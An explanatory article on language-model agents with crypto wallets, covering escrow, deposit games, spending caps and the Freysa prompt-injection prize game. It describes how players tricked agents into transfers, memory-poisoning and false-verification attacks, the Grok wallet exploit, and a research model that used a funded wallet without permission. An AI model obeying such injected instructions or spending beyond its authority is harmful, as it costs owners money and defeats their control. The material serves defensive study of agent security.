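# Language-model agents making binding commitments through blockchain wallets and escrow

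## What makes an agent's promise binding

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Since late 2024, some agents have held cryptocurrency, paid for services with it and taken part in agreements enforced by a program on a blockchain. An agent's owner is the person or firm it acts for. When two agents with different owners want to trade, neither side can look inside the other's agent to find out whether it will do what it has said. One solution is to have code hold the money and apply the terms. How well this works depends on what the code prevents each side from changing.

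### Agents, wallets and contracts

The model in an agent only produces text. To act, it issues commands to tools, which are software services that fetch a web page, place an order or send a payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts the model and its basic supports, such as memory, as the agent, and treats the tools as part of its environment. This division matters for payments because a tool can reject a command that the model has already issued, while a limit written in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows it.

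An agent's money usually sits in an account, commonly called a wallet, on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together and can only add to. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain that also runs programs, has accounts controlled by anyone with the private key, a secret 64-character string used to sign transactions, and accounts that have no key and are controlled by the code stored in them (*Ethereum accounts*). *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the private key a bearer asset because, as with banknotes, whoever has it controls the funds, and the owner cannot revoke it like an ordinary permission. Completed transactions are also final, so an agent that holds a key and misreads an invoice can lose money with no bank to reverse the payment.

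A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and moves them only according to its own rules. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* credits the term to Nick Szabo, who set out the idea in 1994. It compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which releases an item only after the buyer has chosen it and paid enough. Escrow is money that a third party, human or program, holds until a stated condition is met. The Ethereum page gives the example of a contract that keeps money for a child and rejects any withdrawal before a certain date. Anyone can inspect a contract's terms before using it, but the raw data are hard to read and people often approve transactions they do not understand.

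Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, so that a sum promised today is worth about the same when a contract releases it. Stablecoins had a total value of $317 billion on April 6, 2026 (Carapella, Lubis and Vardoulakis, 2026, *Stablecoins in 2025*). USDC, the most common stablecoin in agent payments, is issued by Circle, whose disclosures show that it is fully backed by US Treasury securities, loans secured by those securities, and bank deposits.

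### Disposition, sanctions and code

A promise is binding when the party who made it can no longer break it, or can break it only by incurring a penalty fixed in advance. People often keep promises simply because they are disposed to, and developers try to train a similar disposition into models. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, think this is too weak a basis for trusting agents that act on others' behalf. Training makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A malicious email or web page can redirect a well-disposed agent, and an agent hired from another company may favour that company's products when the client cannot see how it chooses. Even if an agent is reliable, its counterparty cannot tell and has to plan as if it might not be.

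Law and reputation put outside pressure on a party to keep its promises. A firm that breaks a contract, for example, may have to pay compensation, which gives it a reason to perform. Both pressures work poorly on agents. Existing US law does not hold an agent itself responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), and Ciliberto and colleagues add that legal duties would not by themselves make an agent care about breaching them. The people and companies behind the agent may remain liable, but this helps only if the injured party can find them and the sum justifies a lawsuit. Neither is likely for a payment of a few cents to a pseudonymous account. Reputation costs less to enforce, but *Conditional Recall* (2025), which briefly reviews the economics of commitment, notes that it requires accurate monitoring and patient players. On Ethereum,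 a new key-controlled account costs nothing to create, so an owner can abandon a bad reputation for free and has little reason to be patient.

A smart contract can enforce a promise in two ways. It can lock the payment in advance, so that the payer can't withhold it, whatever the payer's motives. Or it can hold a deposit that is lost if the promise is broken. The agent can still break the promise, so a deposit works only if someone cares about losing it. Losing a deposit gives the model no more reason to care than a court judgment would, but it does give the owner a reason, because the money is the owner's, and the owner can instruct or replace the agent.

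A spending limit does not bind a wallet's owner merely because a program enforces it. Suppose a firm gives its purchasing agent a wallet that refuses to pay out more than $100 a day. This protects the firm, which loses at most $100 that day if somebody tricks the agent. But it gives a supplier no assurance of payment, because the firm can raise the cap, cut it to zero or empty the wallet before the invoice arrives, all without the supplier's consent. The cap restricts only the agent. On Ethereum, for example, a key-controlled account can delegate its behaviour to contract code and, as *Ethereum accounts* explains, later change or clear the delegation with a new authorization. The supplier has a commitment only once the money is held where the firm cannot withdraw it at will.

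An example from Ciliberto and colleagues includes both kinds of limit. A family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Their agreement caps spending on the trip at €2,000 and places a separate €300 fee in escrow. The agency receives the fee when the bookings and the visa are in place, and the family gets it back if the visa fails or 30 days pass. The cap protects the family, while the escrow commits the family to paying the agency if it does the work. When the family gives the same job to its own assistant, it keeps the cap but doesn't use escrow, because there is no other party to make a commitment to.

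### A deposit that changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of two players who each gain by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. In one version, each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, since defecting brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both reason this way, each ends up with 1. Promising each other beforehand to cooperate does not help, because the promises don't change any of these numbers.

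Now suppose each player pays 2 units into a smart contract before moving. The contract returns both deposits if both players cooperate or both defect. If only one defects, it gives both deposits to the other player. In each pair below, the first number is the first player's payoff.

| What the players do | Without deposits | With deposits of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Only the second defects | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
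| Only the first defects | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Cooperating now brings a player 2 and defecting brings 1, whether the other player cooperates or defects. Cooperation has therefore become the dominant choice, and neither player needs to trust or even predict the other.

The deposit is larger than it has to be. If the forfeited amount *t* exceeds 1, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − *t*, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating against a defector yields *t*, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Any transfer above 1 unit therefore makes cooperation the better choice, and at exactly 1 the players are indifferent.

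The players don't need to trust each other because the contract pays the forfeited deposit to the victim. If the contract destroyed the deposit instead, a lone defector would still finish with 1, but the betrayed cooperator would again get 0. Mutual cooperation would be stable, but so would mutual defection, since a player who expects the other to defect would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Economists call a transfer that depends on the players' actions a side payment, and researchers have since offered contracts with side payments to language models in experiments.

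This assumes that both players accept the contract and have enough money to lock up. They have reason to accept, since each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it, but the first to deposit needs a refund if the second never does. In a real deal, the gain from defecting may be hard to estimate or may grow after signing, so a deposit that once seemed large enough may turn out to be too small to deter defection.

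The most demanding assumption is that the contract can observe the actions. In the game, players submit their moves to the program. In commerce, "cooperate" may mean "delivered a competent translation", and nothing on a blockchain records whether a translation is competent. Confirming such facts is a separate problem. Poor observation weakens the deposit. If the contract misses a lone defection with probability *q*, and then returns both deposits, the expected transfer is (1 − *q*)*t*, which must exceed 1 for players who care about average payoffs. With a deposit of 2, the contract must catch more than half of all lone defections. If it also sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection, the deposit must be larger still.

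### Contracts that react to other contracts

A contract can also choose the player's action. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies players who commit to a reaction function instead of an action. A reaction function is a rule, fixed in a deployed contract, that gives the player's action for every combination of the other players' actions. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point, meaning that each player *i*'s action *a*ᵢ equals that player's rule *R*ᵢ applied to the others' actions.

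With the example's payoffs and no deposits to forfeit, each player has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other, or do the opposite of the other. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when both players choose to copy. Their rules are then consistent with both mutual cooperation, which pays (2, 2), and mutual defection, which pays (1, 1), and the model assumes that the players get the outcome they both prefer. A player who switches to "always defect" leaves (1, 1) as the only consistent outcome and drops from 2 to 1. "Always cooperate" would not sustain mutual cooperation, because the other player would respond with "always defect" and collect 3.

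The general theorem for two players is that commitments of this sort can support an outcome if and only if each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1, so commitments can support mutual cooperation but not one-sided exploitation. Game theorists have long known similar results for repeated games, where the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. Here a single round is enough because the retaliation is already written into the contract.

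This result is encouraging but less clear-cut than the deposit example. Mutual defection is also consistent with the rules, and the model excludes it only by assuming that players expect the better outcome. The model also treats any consistent outcome as better than a clash of rules that produces none. With four or more players, or three who have at least three actions each, some set of rules supports every possible outcome, including terrible ones. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore look for safe rules, under which a player never gets less than the amount they could guarantee alone. Copying is safe in the prisoner's dilemma. For a group that funds a shared good, they favour matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If everyone else uses that rule, a member who never contributes brings all contributions down to zero, leaving nothing to free-ride on.

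In one proposed implementation, each player deposits the most they might invest. A coordinating contract collects the rules, computes a consistent outcome, makes the investments and returns the rest. The contract needs no information about the outside world because the actions are payments out of escrow. Most agreements to do work do require such information.

### The case for commitment devices as infrastructure

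Chan and colleagues list commitment devices among the systems that should be built around agents, as distinct from improvements to the agents themselves. They compare these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, which shape how drivers interact, as opposed to driver training, which changes the drivers. Even rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate, and a key reason is that they cannot make credible commitments. Making an agent better at following its owner's instructions does not by itself solve this problem.

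The paper describes two main uses for binding commitments. Agents with money could fund projects through assurance contracts, where contributions take effect only if enough others contribute, as on Kickstarter. Agents could also agree to refrain from something risky as long as others do too. For example, future agents that develop AI or run AI companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

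Many of the ways people make promises binding depend on physical enforcement or social norms, and it is unclear how reliably language models respond to either. Chan and colleagues consider smart contracts more promising in the short term. One agent can write and deploy a contract that pays another under certain conditions, and the other can verify the terms. Two humans could do the same, so agents need no special version of the technology.

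These commitment devices have serious limits. Many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and a smart contract can't be used without a reliable digital source for those facts. Users may also be able to get around some devices. For example, if the commitment is a change to the model's weights that makes it act in a certain way, the user can shut the agent down. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit funds to a project the user does not want. Cooperation among agents can also harm people outside the group, as when a contract that works as designed helps two sellers keep a promise to hold prices up.

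Chan and colleagues also include rollbacks on their list, meaning mechanisms that undo an agent's actions after a malfunction or a hijacking. Rollbacks conflict with binding commitments because any mechanism for reversing a mistake could also be used to reverse a promise. Chan and colleagues suggest a partial compromise, in which the parties agree in advance that an independent monitor may reverse a transaction if it finds that one agent manipulated the other. The monitor then becomes part of the contract, and both sides have to trust it.

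### Four questions to ask of each case

An arrangement that lets agents make commitments can be strong in one respect and ineffective in another. Four questions help identify its strengths and weaknesses.

1. Whom does it bind: the agent, its owner or the other party?
2. To what does it bind them?
3. What fact must the code learn before it acts?
4. Who can still undo it?

The spending cap limits the agent to $100 a day until the owner lifts it. Enforcing it requires only the payment amounts, which the code already has. In the deposit game, each player commits to forfeit 2 units if they alone defect, so the code also needs a record of who defected. We assumed that nobody could undo this commitment.

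That supposition needs checking on a real blockchain. Nobody can alter a program once it is on Ethereum, but *Upgrading smart contracts* describes several ways to get around this. In a common one, users send requests to a permanent contract, called a proxy, which forwards them to a second contract containing the rules. The proxy's administrator can switch it to a contract with different rules, so users have to trust the administrator not to do so arbitrarily. Some projects add a timelock, a compulsory delay before any change, so that users who object can leave first, but this gives little protection to a party whose deposit must stay locked until a job is finished.

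The money itself may also have an administrator. Circle can block any address, including a smart contract's, from sending or receiving its stablecoins, and its policy allows this when the security of the network is at stake or the law requires it. In May 2026, a US federal judge hearing a suit by investors against the creator of a project called Overnight Finance ordered Circle to block a contract belonging to the cryptography firm Zama, which was not a party to the suit. Most of the disputed money had gone into that contract. The order trapped about $12.6 million, according to The Block's *Court-ordered Circle freeze traps $12.6 million in Zama cUSDC contract* (2026), and locked out every depositor because the contract pooled its users' funds. The court lifted the freeze on June 1, about three days later, but The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract* points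 out that Circle can still block a pooled contract on a court order. An escrow contract holding USDC for two agents could be frozen in the same way, halfway through a job, because of a dispute that involves neither of them.

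## Freysa, an agent told never to release its money

In November 2024, a team of anonymous developers launched Freysa, an agent that held ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and was instructed never to give any away. Anyone could pay to try to persuade it to release the money. The ban was a prompt-stated rule, written only in the model's instructions. The game also had code-enforced limits, which a program outside the model applied, and only the prompt-stated rule failed.

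### How the game worked

The game opened on 22 November on Base, a network built on Ethereum, with about $3,000 in the prize pool. The first message cost $10 and each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, so the price doubled about every 89 messages. The price was capped at $4,500 but never came close to that. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 70% of each fee went into the pool, 15% went back to the players and 15% went towards future rounds. If a message led the model to approve a transfer, its sender received the whole pool.

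The game also had a plan for distributing the prize pool if nobody won. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the published code repository, describes a timer that would start after 1,500 messages. If an hour then passed without a new message, the last sender would get 10% of the pool and all participants would share the rest in proportion to the number of messages they had sent. The summary also lists a limit of 1,000 characters per message.

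The model's public instructions included the sentence "Under no circumstances agree to give people money" and added that nothing anyone said could change the rule, but the model could still call a function that approved a transfer. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes the game in his blog post *0xfreysa/agent* as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means getting a model to treat an outsider's text as a legitimate instruction. Willison is sceptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, but here anyone could inspect both the prompt and the source code.

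Over the following week, 195 players sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. The model rejected the first 481 messages. The winner then led it to misread what its transfer function did, and it approved the payment. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) puts the prize at $47,316.05 (13.19 ETH). The winning message cost about $445.

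### What the code enforced and what it left to the model

Code set the price of each message, added the agreed share to the pool and paid out when the model approved. Players could not negotiate the price, but no code enforced the instruction to refuse. When the model called the approval function, the software paid out, with no way to check whether the approval was a mistake.

The payout rule committed the organisers to paying anyone who got the model to approve a transfer, and that commitment held even though the approval went against their instructions to the model. The ban on transfers was not binding. The organisers could have enforced it by leaving the payout function out of the contract, but the game depended on a payout being possible.

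The payout promise also depended on who controlled the agent's signing key. A language model runs on a server outside the blockchain, so its decisions have to be sent to the contract as signed instructions, which whoever controls the key could forge or withhold. By February 2025, according to onchainlu's *Freysa*, the project kept its keys in secure hardware that its own developers could not open, and a committee had to approve changes to the agent's code. These measures protect players from the operators, but they do not protect the money from a player who tricks the model into approving a transfer, because the hardware signs that transfer like any other.

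### How long a rule survives repeated attempts

Suppose each message succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it. The rule then survives *n* messages with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One success in 482 messages suggests a *p* of 1/482, or about 0.2%, and the chance of surviving all 482 is

(481/482)⁴⁸² ≈ 0.37.

An agent that resists 99.8% of attacks would lose its money about 63% of the time in a game of 482 messages. It would have an even chance of losing the money within about 334 messages, and only about a 4% chance of lasting the 1,500 messages needed to start the timer. To have a 95% chance of surviving 482 messages, an agent could fail no more than about once in 9,400 messages. Even an agent that fails once in 100,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing within a year if it receives 1,000 hostile messages a day.

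A single success is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 131.

The assumptions are also wrong, in ways that push the answer in opposite directions. Real attempts are not independent. Freysa's players wrote in a public chat, where they could learn from one another's failures, and the model received earlier messages along with each new one. Players also repeat ideas. If the 482 messages had been copies of ten arguments, each of which either worked on this model or didn't, the rule would have faced only ten tests. With a 1/482 chance of failing each, it would have held about 98% of the time.

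Attempts also differ in quality. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players in which roughly a third solved every task while many solved very little. Such differences in skill make a rule less safe than the average success rate suggests. In the extreme case, 481 messages with no chance of working and one certain to work also have an average success rate of 1/482, but the rule is certain to fail.

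Freysa's fees probably widened these differences. Leaving aside refunds and consolation payments, the last message, which cost about $445, was worth the fee only to a player who thought they had at least a 1 in 106 chance of winning $47,316. At 1 in 482, the expected winnings were $98. Idle attempts became expensive, and the people still paying had reason to think they had found an approach that might work. The 37% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks accumulate.

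### The later rounds

The organisers changed the rules and added defences, and players won the next two rounds as well.

| Round | What players had to obtain | Highest possible fee | Share of fees in the prize | Sum won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act I, November 2024 | Approval of a transfer | $4,500 | 70% | $47,316.05 |
| Act II, from late 2024 | Approval of a transfer | $20 | 70% | $12,920.08 |
| Act III, from December 2024 | The words "I love you" | $200 | 80% | $20,843.04 |

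Act II kept the ban on transfers. *Freysa AI Explained*, a blog post by the payments company Plisio, mentions stronger safeguards without specifying them, and The Block reports that the winner succeeded in much the same way as before. The low fee cap let more people play. If the prize pool again started at about $3,000, it would have taken roughly 700 messages to reach the sum won, since no message could add more than $14. The second version may therefore have lasted longer than the first before it failed.

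In Act III the organisers kept the instructions secret at first, then revealed them over seven days. They also added a second model, the "guardian angel", which AI Plain and Simple's *Could you convince an AI bot to fall in love with you?* (2024) describes as monitoring the conversations. *What Is Freysa (FAI)?*, a guide from the exchange Crypto.com, says it filters out manipulative messages before they reach the main agent. A player still won within the permitted five messages. This is weaker evidence about guarding money, since the player had to obtain a declaration of affection rather than a payment. It does show that a second language model is not equivalent to a coded limit, because the filter can also misjudge a message.

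The project then moved from refusal games to contests that players could win without breaking a rule. Two writing contests, Meme Engine and Encyclopedia Galactica, paid out $15,632 and $6,842, bringing total winnings to about $103,000. In Act IV, which began on 22 February 2025, more than 1,200 AI "twins" of their users competed for influence on a closed social network, with a pool that Plisio puts at over $200,000.

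### Other public challenges

Several later projects turned Freysa's format into a marketplace. In Nethermind's *Teeception*, anyone can deploy an agent that holds ETH, and whoever gets the agent to break its instructions takes the money. SUI Sentinel offers the same contest with SUI, another cryptocurrency, and pays the agent's creator for every failed attack. InjectMe, which HackQuest lists as a 2026 hackathon entry, lets the creator keep everything if nobody wins. These payments give people a reason to write strong defences as well as strong attacks.

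Larger experiments have used real prizes but simulated money. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes and agents built on 22 leading models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and produced over 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts. This rate is only loosely comparable to Freysa's 1 in 482, because the contest covered many kinds of forbidden behaviour and gave players immediate feedback.

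*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the closest thing to a repeat of Freysa with current models. Between March and August 2026, members of the public tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to forbidden recipients, for prizes totalling $6,500. Nobody claimed the top prize of $5,000, but at that level a program outside the model refused every payment, so fooling the model was not enough to win.

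Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 recorded attacks on 14 models, with and without the outside check. The most useful results come from the three levels where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients. Without the check, the agent paid someone who was not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs. This is about 1 in 550, close to Freysa's rate, though probably by coincidence. With the check, the agent paid no unapproved recipients in 69,297 runs, and it still made a permitted payment in 25,370 of them.

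The zero is unsurprising, because the program compares each recipient with a list and ignores the conversation. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the check. The models attempted payments about equally often in both conditions, which is more informative because it shows that the check did not work by making them more cautious. A payment to an approved recipient can still be illegitimate, since an attacker may have talked the agent into making it for no good reason.

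The models differed considerably. Five of the 14 made no forbidden payments at these levels. One group of 103 attacks, which contained false evidence that the recipient had already passed a check, accounted for 112 of the 140 failures. It worked on seven models:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash
- GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna
- GLM-5.3
- Kimi K3
- Qwen3.8 Max

It failed on GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3 and all the Claude and Gemini models in the test. No attack at these levels beat more than five models.

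A better model clearly helps, but a clean record in this test is limited evidence of safety. The replayed messages were fixed, so no attacker could study a particular model's refusals and adjust. All 140 failures also came from just 24 of the 790 sessions in which people had written the attacks, and 67 came from a single session. Without that session, there would have been 73 failures, or about half as many.

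### The objection that it was only a game

Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress argued in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say* that Freysa's defeat revealed nothing new, because the winner had exploited a known weakness, and that AI systems used in finance and healthcare have safeguards that would have stopped the attack. The organisers also designed the game to be won. They published the agent's instructions, advertised a prize and left out the protections a bank would use. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* classes the episode as an AI incident involving harm to property, which seems a stretch because the organisers had offered the prize to anyone who could win it.

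The objection is right that Freysa's failure rate of 1 in 482 doesn't estimate how often a company's purchasing agent would lose money, because most people who write to such an agent are not trying to rob it. Freysa's unnamed 2024 model is also a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

But the game was unusually easy for the defender in one respect. The rule had no exceptions, so the model could have followed it perfectly by refusing every request. A purchasing agent has to pay some people and refuse others, so it must check invoices, recognise suppliers and decide whether prices are fair, which gives an attacker much more to argue about. Freysa's attackers also paid for every attempt, up to about $445 each by the end, whereas an email to a company's agent costs almost nothing. Such losses also happen outside games. In May 2026 an attacker talked two deployed agents into sending away tokens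 worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Geftic recommends that the agent pass withdrawals and other risky requests to a person. Another expert in the same article wants both an AI system and a human to approve any movement of funds. Both precautions are sensible because they take the final decision away from the model. The same reasoning applies when two traders leave their deposits with a language model told to pay only on delivery, since either trader can keep trying to persuade it to release the other's deposit early for as long as it accepts messages.

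## Wallets whose spending limits are written in code

Freysa's organisers had offered their money as a prize, but other agents have lost money that their owners meant to keep. A spending limit outside the model could have prevented or reduced these losses only if it covered the asset that was lost and an intruder could not remove it.

### Three losses

AIXBT is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 an intruder reportedly broke into its operators' dashboard and queued two fraudulent instructions, and the agent sent the intruder 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team then paused the dashboard and moved to new keys. A more sceptical model might not have helped, because the instructions came through a channel the agent was supposed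 to obey. A daily cap would have limited the loss, unless the intruder could raise it from the same dashboard.

The second loss seems to have been a mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL into $1 million. In February 2026 a user of the social network X asked it for 4 SOL, and it sent about 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values them at $441,788 and cites observers who suspected a decimal or interface error. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that wiped the agent's record of its balance, which led it to mistake its whole holding for a recent purchase.

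A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer under either explanation if it covered that token, but many caps would not. The caps on Circle's agent wallets, for example, cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token. A dollar cap on a thinly traded token also needs a reliable price. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the transfer at roughly $250,000, but the recipient raised only about $40,000 from the part they sold.

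The third case is the May 2026 manipulation of two agents mentioned in the previous section. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a wallet run by Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts on X. An attacker got Grok to publish text that Bankrbot treated as a payment order. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that nobody stole a key. The software restricted transfers, but an outsider could remove the restriction. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first unlocked the wallet's transfer tools by sending it a digital collectible. Bankr says that about 80% of the money has been returned. A list of approved recipients that only the owner could add to would have blocked the transfer.

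### How the account checks a payment

A spending limit can be written into the account that holds the money. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two Ethereum standards that allow this. ERC-4337 lets a smart contract serve as the account, and EIP-7702 lets an ordinary key-controlled account temporarily adopt a contract's code. With either standard, the owner can give an agent limited authority and later revoke it, without handing over the key that controls the whole account.

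A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The owner puts money in a contract account and keeps the key that administers it.
2. The owner registers a second key for the agent, often called a session key, with an expiry date, a cap per payment, a cap per day and a list of allowed recipients.
3. The agent signs a payment request with the session key and submits it to the account.
4. The account's code checks that the key is still valid, the recipient is on the list and the amount is within the cap per payment. It also checks that the amount, added to what the key has already spent that day, stays within the daily cap.
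5. If the request passes, the code pays and updates the day's total. If it fails any check, no money moves.
6. Above a set amount, the code also requires the owner's signature.

Like the outside check in Uchibeke's test of payment agents, the code never receives the conversation behind a request.

In step 6, approving one payment should not loosen the limits on the next. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating authority, a company's agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. The manager who appointed the agent can approve this payment, but the agent's limits stay the same. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact action and making each approval valid only once, so that an attacker cannot get a harmless payment approved and then change the recipient.

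A token allowance is a simpler device, in which the token's own contract lets the agent's account draw up to a fixed amount from the owner's account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, lists it as another way to delegate spending. A standard allowance caps the total but does not set a daily limit or restrict who can receive the tokens.

The checks can also run away from the blockchain, which changes who can alter them.

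| Where the check runs | Who can change the limit | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In a contract account on the blockchain | Whoever holds the owner's key | Theft of that key, or a bug in the contract |
| On the wallet provider's servers or secure hardware | The owner, by logging in, and the provider | A stolen login, or a fault or intrusion at the provider |
| In the agent's own software | Anyone who can edit the software, possibly including the agent | Any route to the signing key that avoids the check |

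Checks on the blockchain are the easiest for outsiders to verify, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes them as rigid, expensive and often too public for institutions. A list of allowed recipients, for example, could reveal a firm's suppliers. The paper recommends keeping firm limits, such as caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible and leaving matters of judgement to other systems. Cost matters most for small payments. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) estimates that an elaborate set of checks would add between $0.10 and $3.08 to the cost of an Ethereum transaction, depending on network fees, or 2% to 62% of a $5 payment. Networks built on Ethereum usually charge far less.

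### What the wallet companies offer

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, keeps the private keys of its agent wallets in its own secure hardware, where the model cannot reach them, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. Owners can cap each payment and each session. In one version, only the owner can change these caps or send USDC to an address of their choice, and the agent can pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for charging for web requests. In the command-line version, the agent can also send money and trade tokens, which makes the caps more important. A session cap would not limit an agent's total spending if the agent could start new sessions freely, because it would get a fresh allowance each time.

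Circle's wallets cap spending per transaction, day, week and month, with a default limit of 100 USDC a month if the owner sets none. To change a policy, the owner must enter a one-time code that Circle emails them. This is a barrier to an agent changing its own limits unless it can read the owner's email, which assistants are commonly asked to do.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, announced its own wallets in August 2026. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes an Account Wallet for the owner and a Virtual Wallet for each agent. Each Virtual Wallet has an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. When spending reaches the limit, a person in charge of the Account Wallet can raise the limit or approve a one-time top-up. Papper argues that caps give agents more freedom, since an owner can let an agent with $10 try dozens of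 services that cost a few cents each.

So far this is mostly a plan. According to Cloudflare's documentation of 19 August, customers could reserve a wallet name but not yet hold or send money. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the companion service for sellers was in a closed test for eligible US businesses at the end of September.

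Each of these limits applies only to a particular wallet, and an agent with broad access to a computer may find another. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model that needed tokens on a test network used a funded wallet without permission.

### A wallet with a $50 daily cap

Suppose an owner keeps $47,000 in a contract account, about as much as Freysa lost, and lets an agent spend up to $5 per payment and $50 per day. An attacker who controls the agent completely can take at most $50 a day, or $1,500 (3.2% of the balance) in a 30-day month. Emptying the account would take 940 days, which gives the owner plenty of time to notice.

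Most of this protection comes from the daily cap. With only the $5 cap per payment, an attacker making one payment per second would take everything in 9,400 payments, or just over two and a half hours. The cap per payment still limits the damage from mistakes, because a misplaced decimal point can cost no more than $5.

The maximum loss also depends on how the wallet defines a day. If the total resets at midnight, the attacker can take $50 just before midnight and another $50 just after. A 720-hour period (30 full days) can also include parts of 31 calendar days, which raises the maximum monthly loss to $1,550. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours instead prevents both problems.

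The agent can also waste the whole allowance without breaking a rule. Suppose it needs a file of historical prices and reads on a web page that such data should be trusted only if ten sellers supply the same figures. It pays ten sellers on the approved list $5 each for the same file. Every payment is within the cap, and together they use up the $50 allowance. The agent may do the same tomorrow if the false advice stays in its memory. Whoever wrote the page profits if they own one of the sellers.

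InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that an allowance, a merchant list and a maximum payment form a budget but not a policy. Each checks the current payment against a fixed limit, not against other payments. A rule against paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour would have stopped the second purchase. *Bounded Agents* proposes controls of this kind, which check each action against the session's full history for forbidden combinations. Recognising "the same thing" is difficult, however. Code can easily compare addresses and amounts, but deciding that two differently named files are the same purchase may require a language model, which an attacker can try to mislead.

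Even a simple daily limit can fail if the agent makes several payments at once. Suppose an agent with a $50 limit has spent $45 and sends three more payments of $5 together. If the software checks all three before updating the total, each appears to bring it to $50, and the agent spends $60 that day. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance handles this. A contract account on Ethereum avoids the problem because the network processes transactions one after another. A provider can avoid it by reserving the money for each payment before authorising it, as *Provable Authority* proposes.

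### Prompt defences and coded defences in tests

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested agents built with ElizaOS, a popular framework for cryptocurrency agents. They used a reply on X to get one agent to send real ether to an outsider. Telling the model to treat such replies as data, not instructions, stopped this attack. It did not stop attacks that planted false records in the agent's memory, because the model treated those records as its own history.

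The researchers then built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attacks, and tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on its multi-step tasks. Attacks through outside text almost never worked on the strongest model, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. In a separate test on simpler tasks, extra training cut the success rate of memory attacks on a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7%, while warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of them.

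Newer models may do better, but as in Freysa's game, even a low failure rate adds up over many attempts. A list of approved recipients doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so if a false record there gives the attacker's address as a supplier's, the account still rejects the payment.

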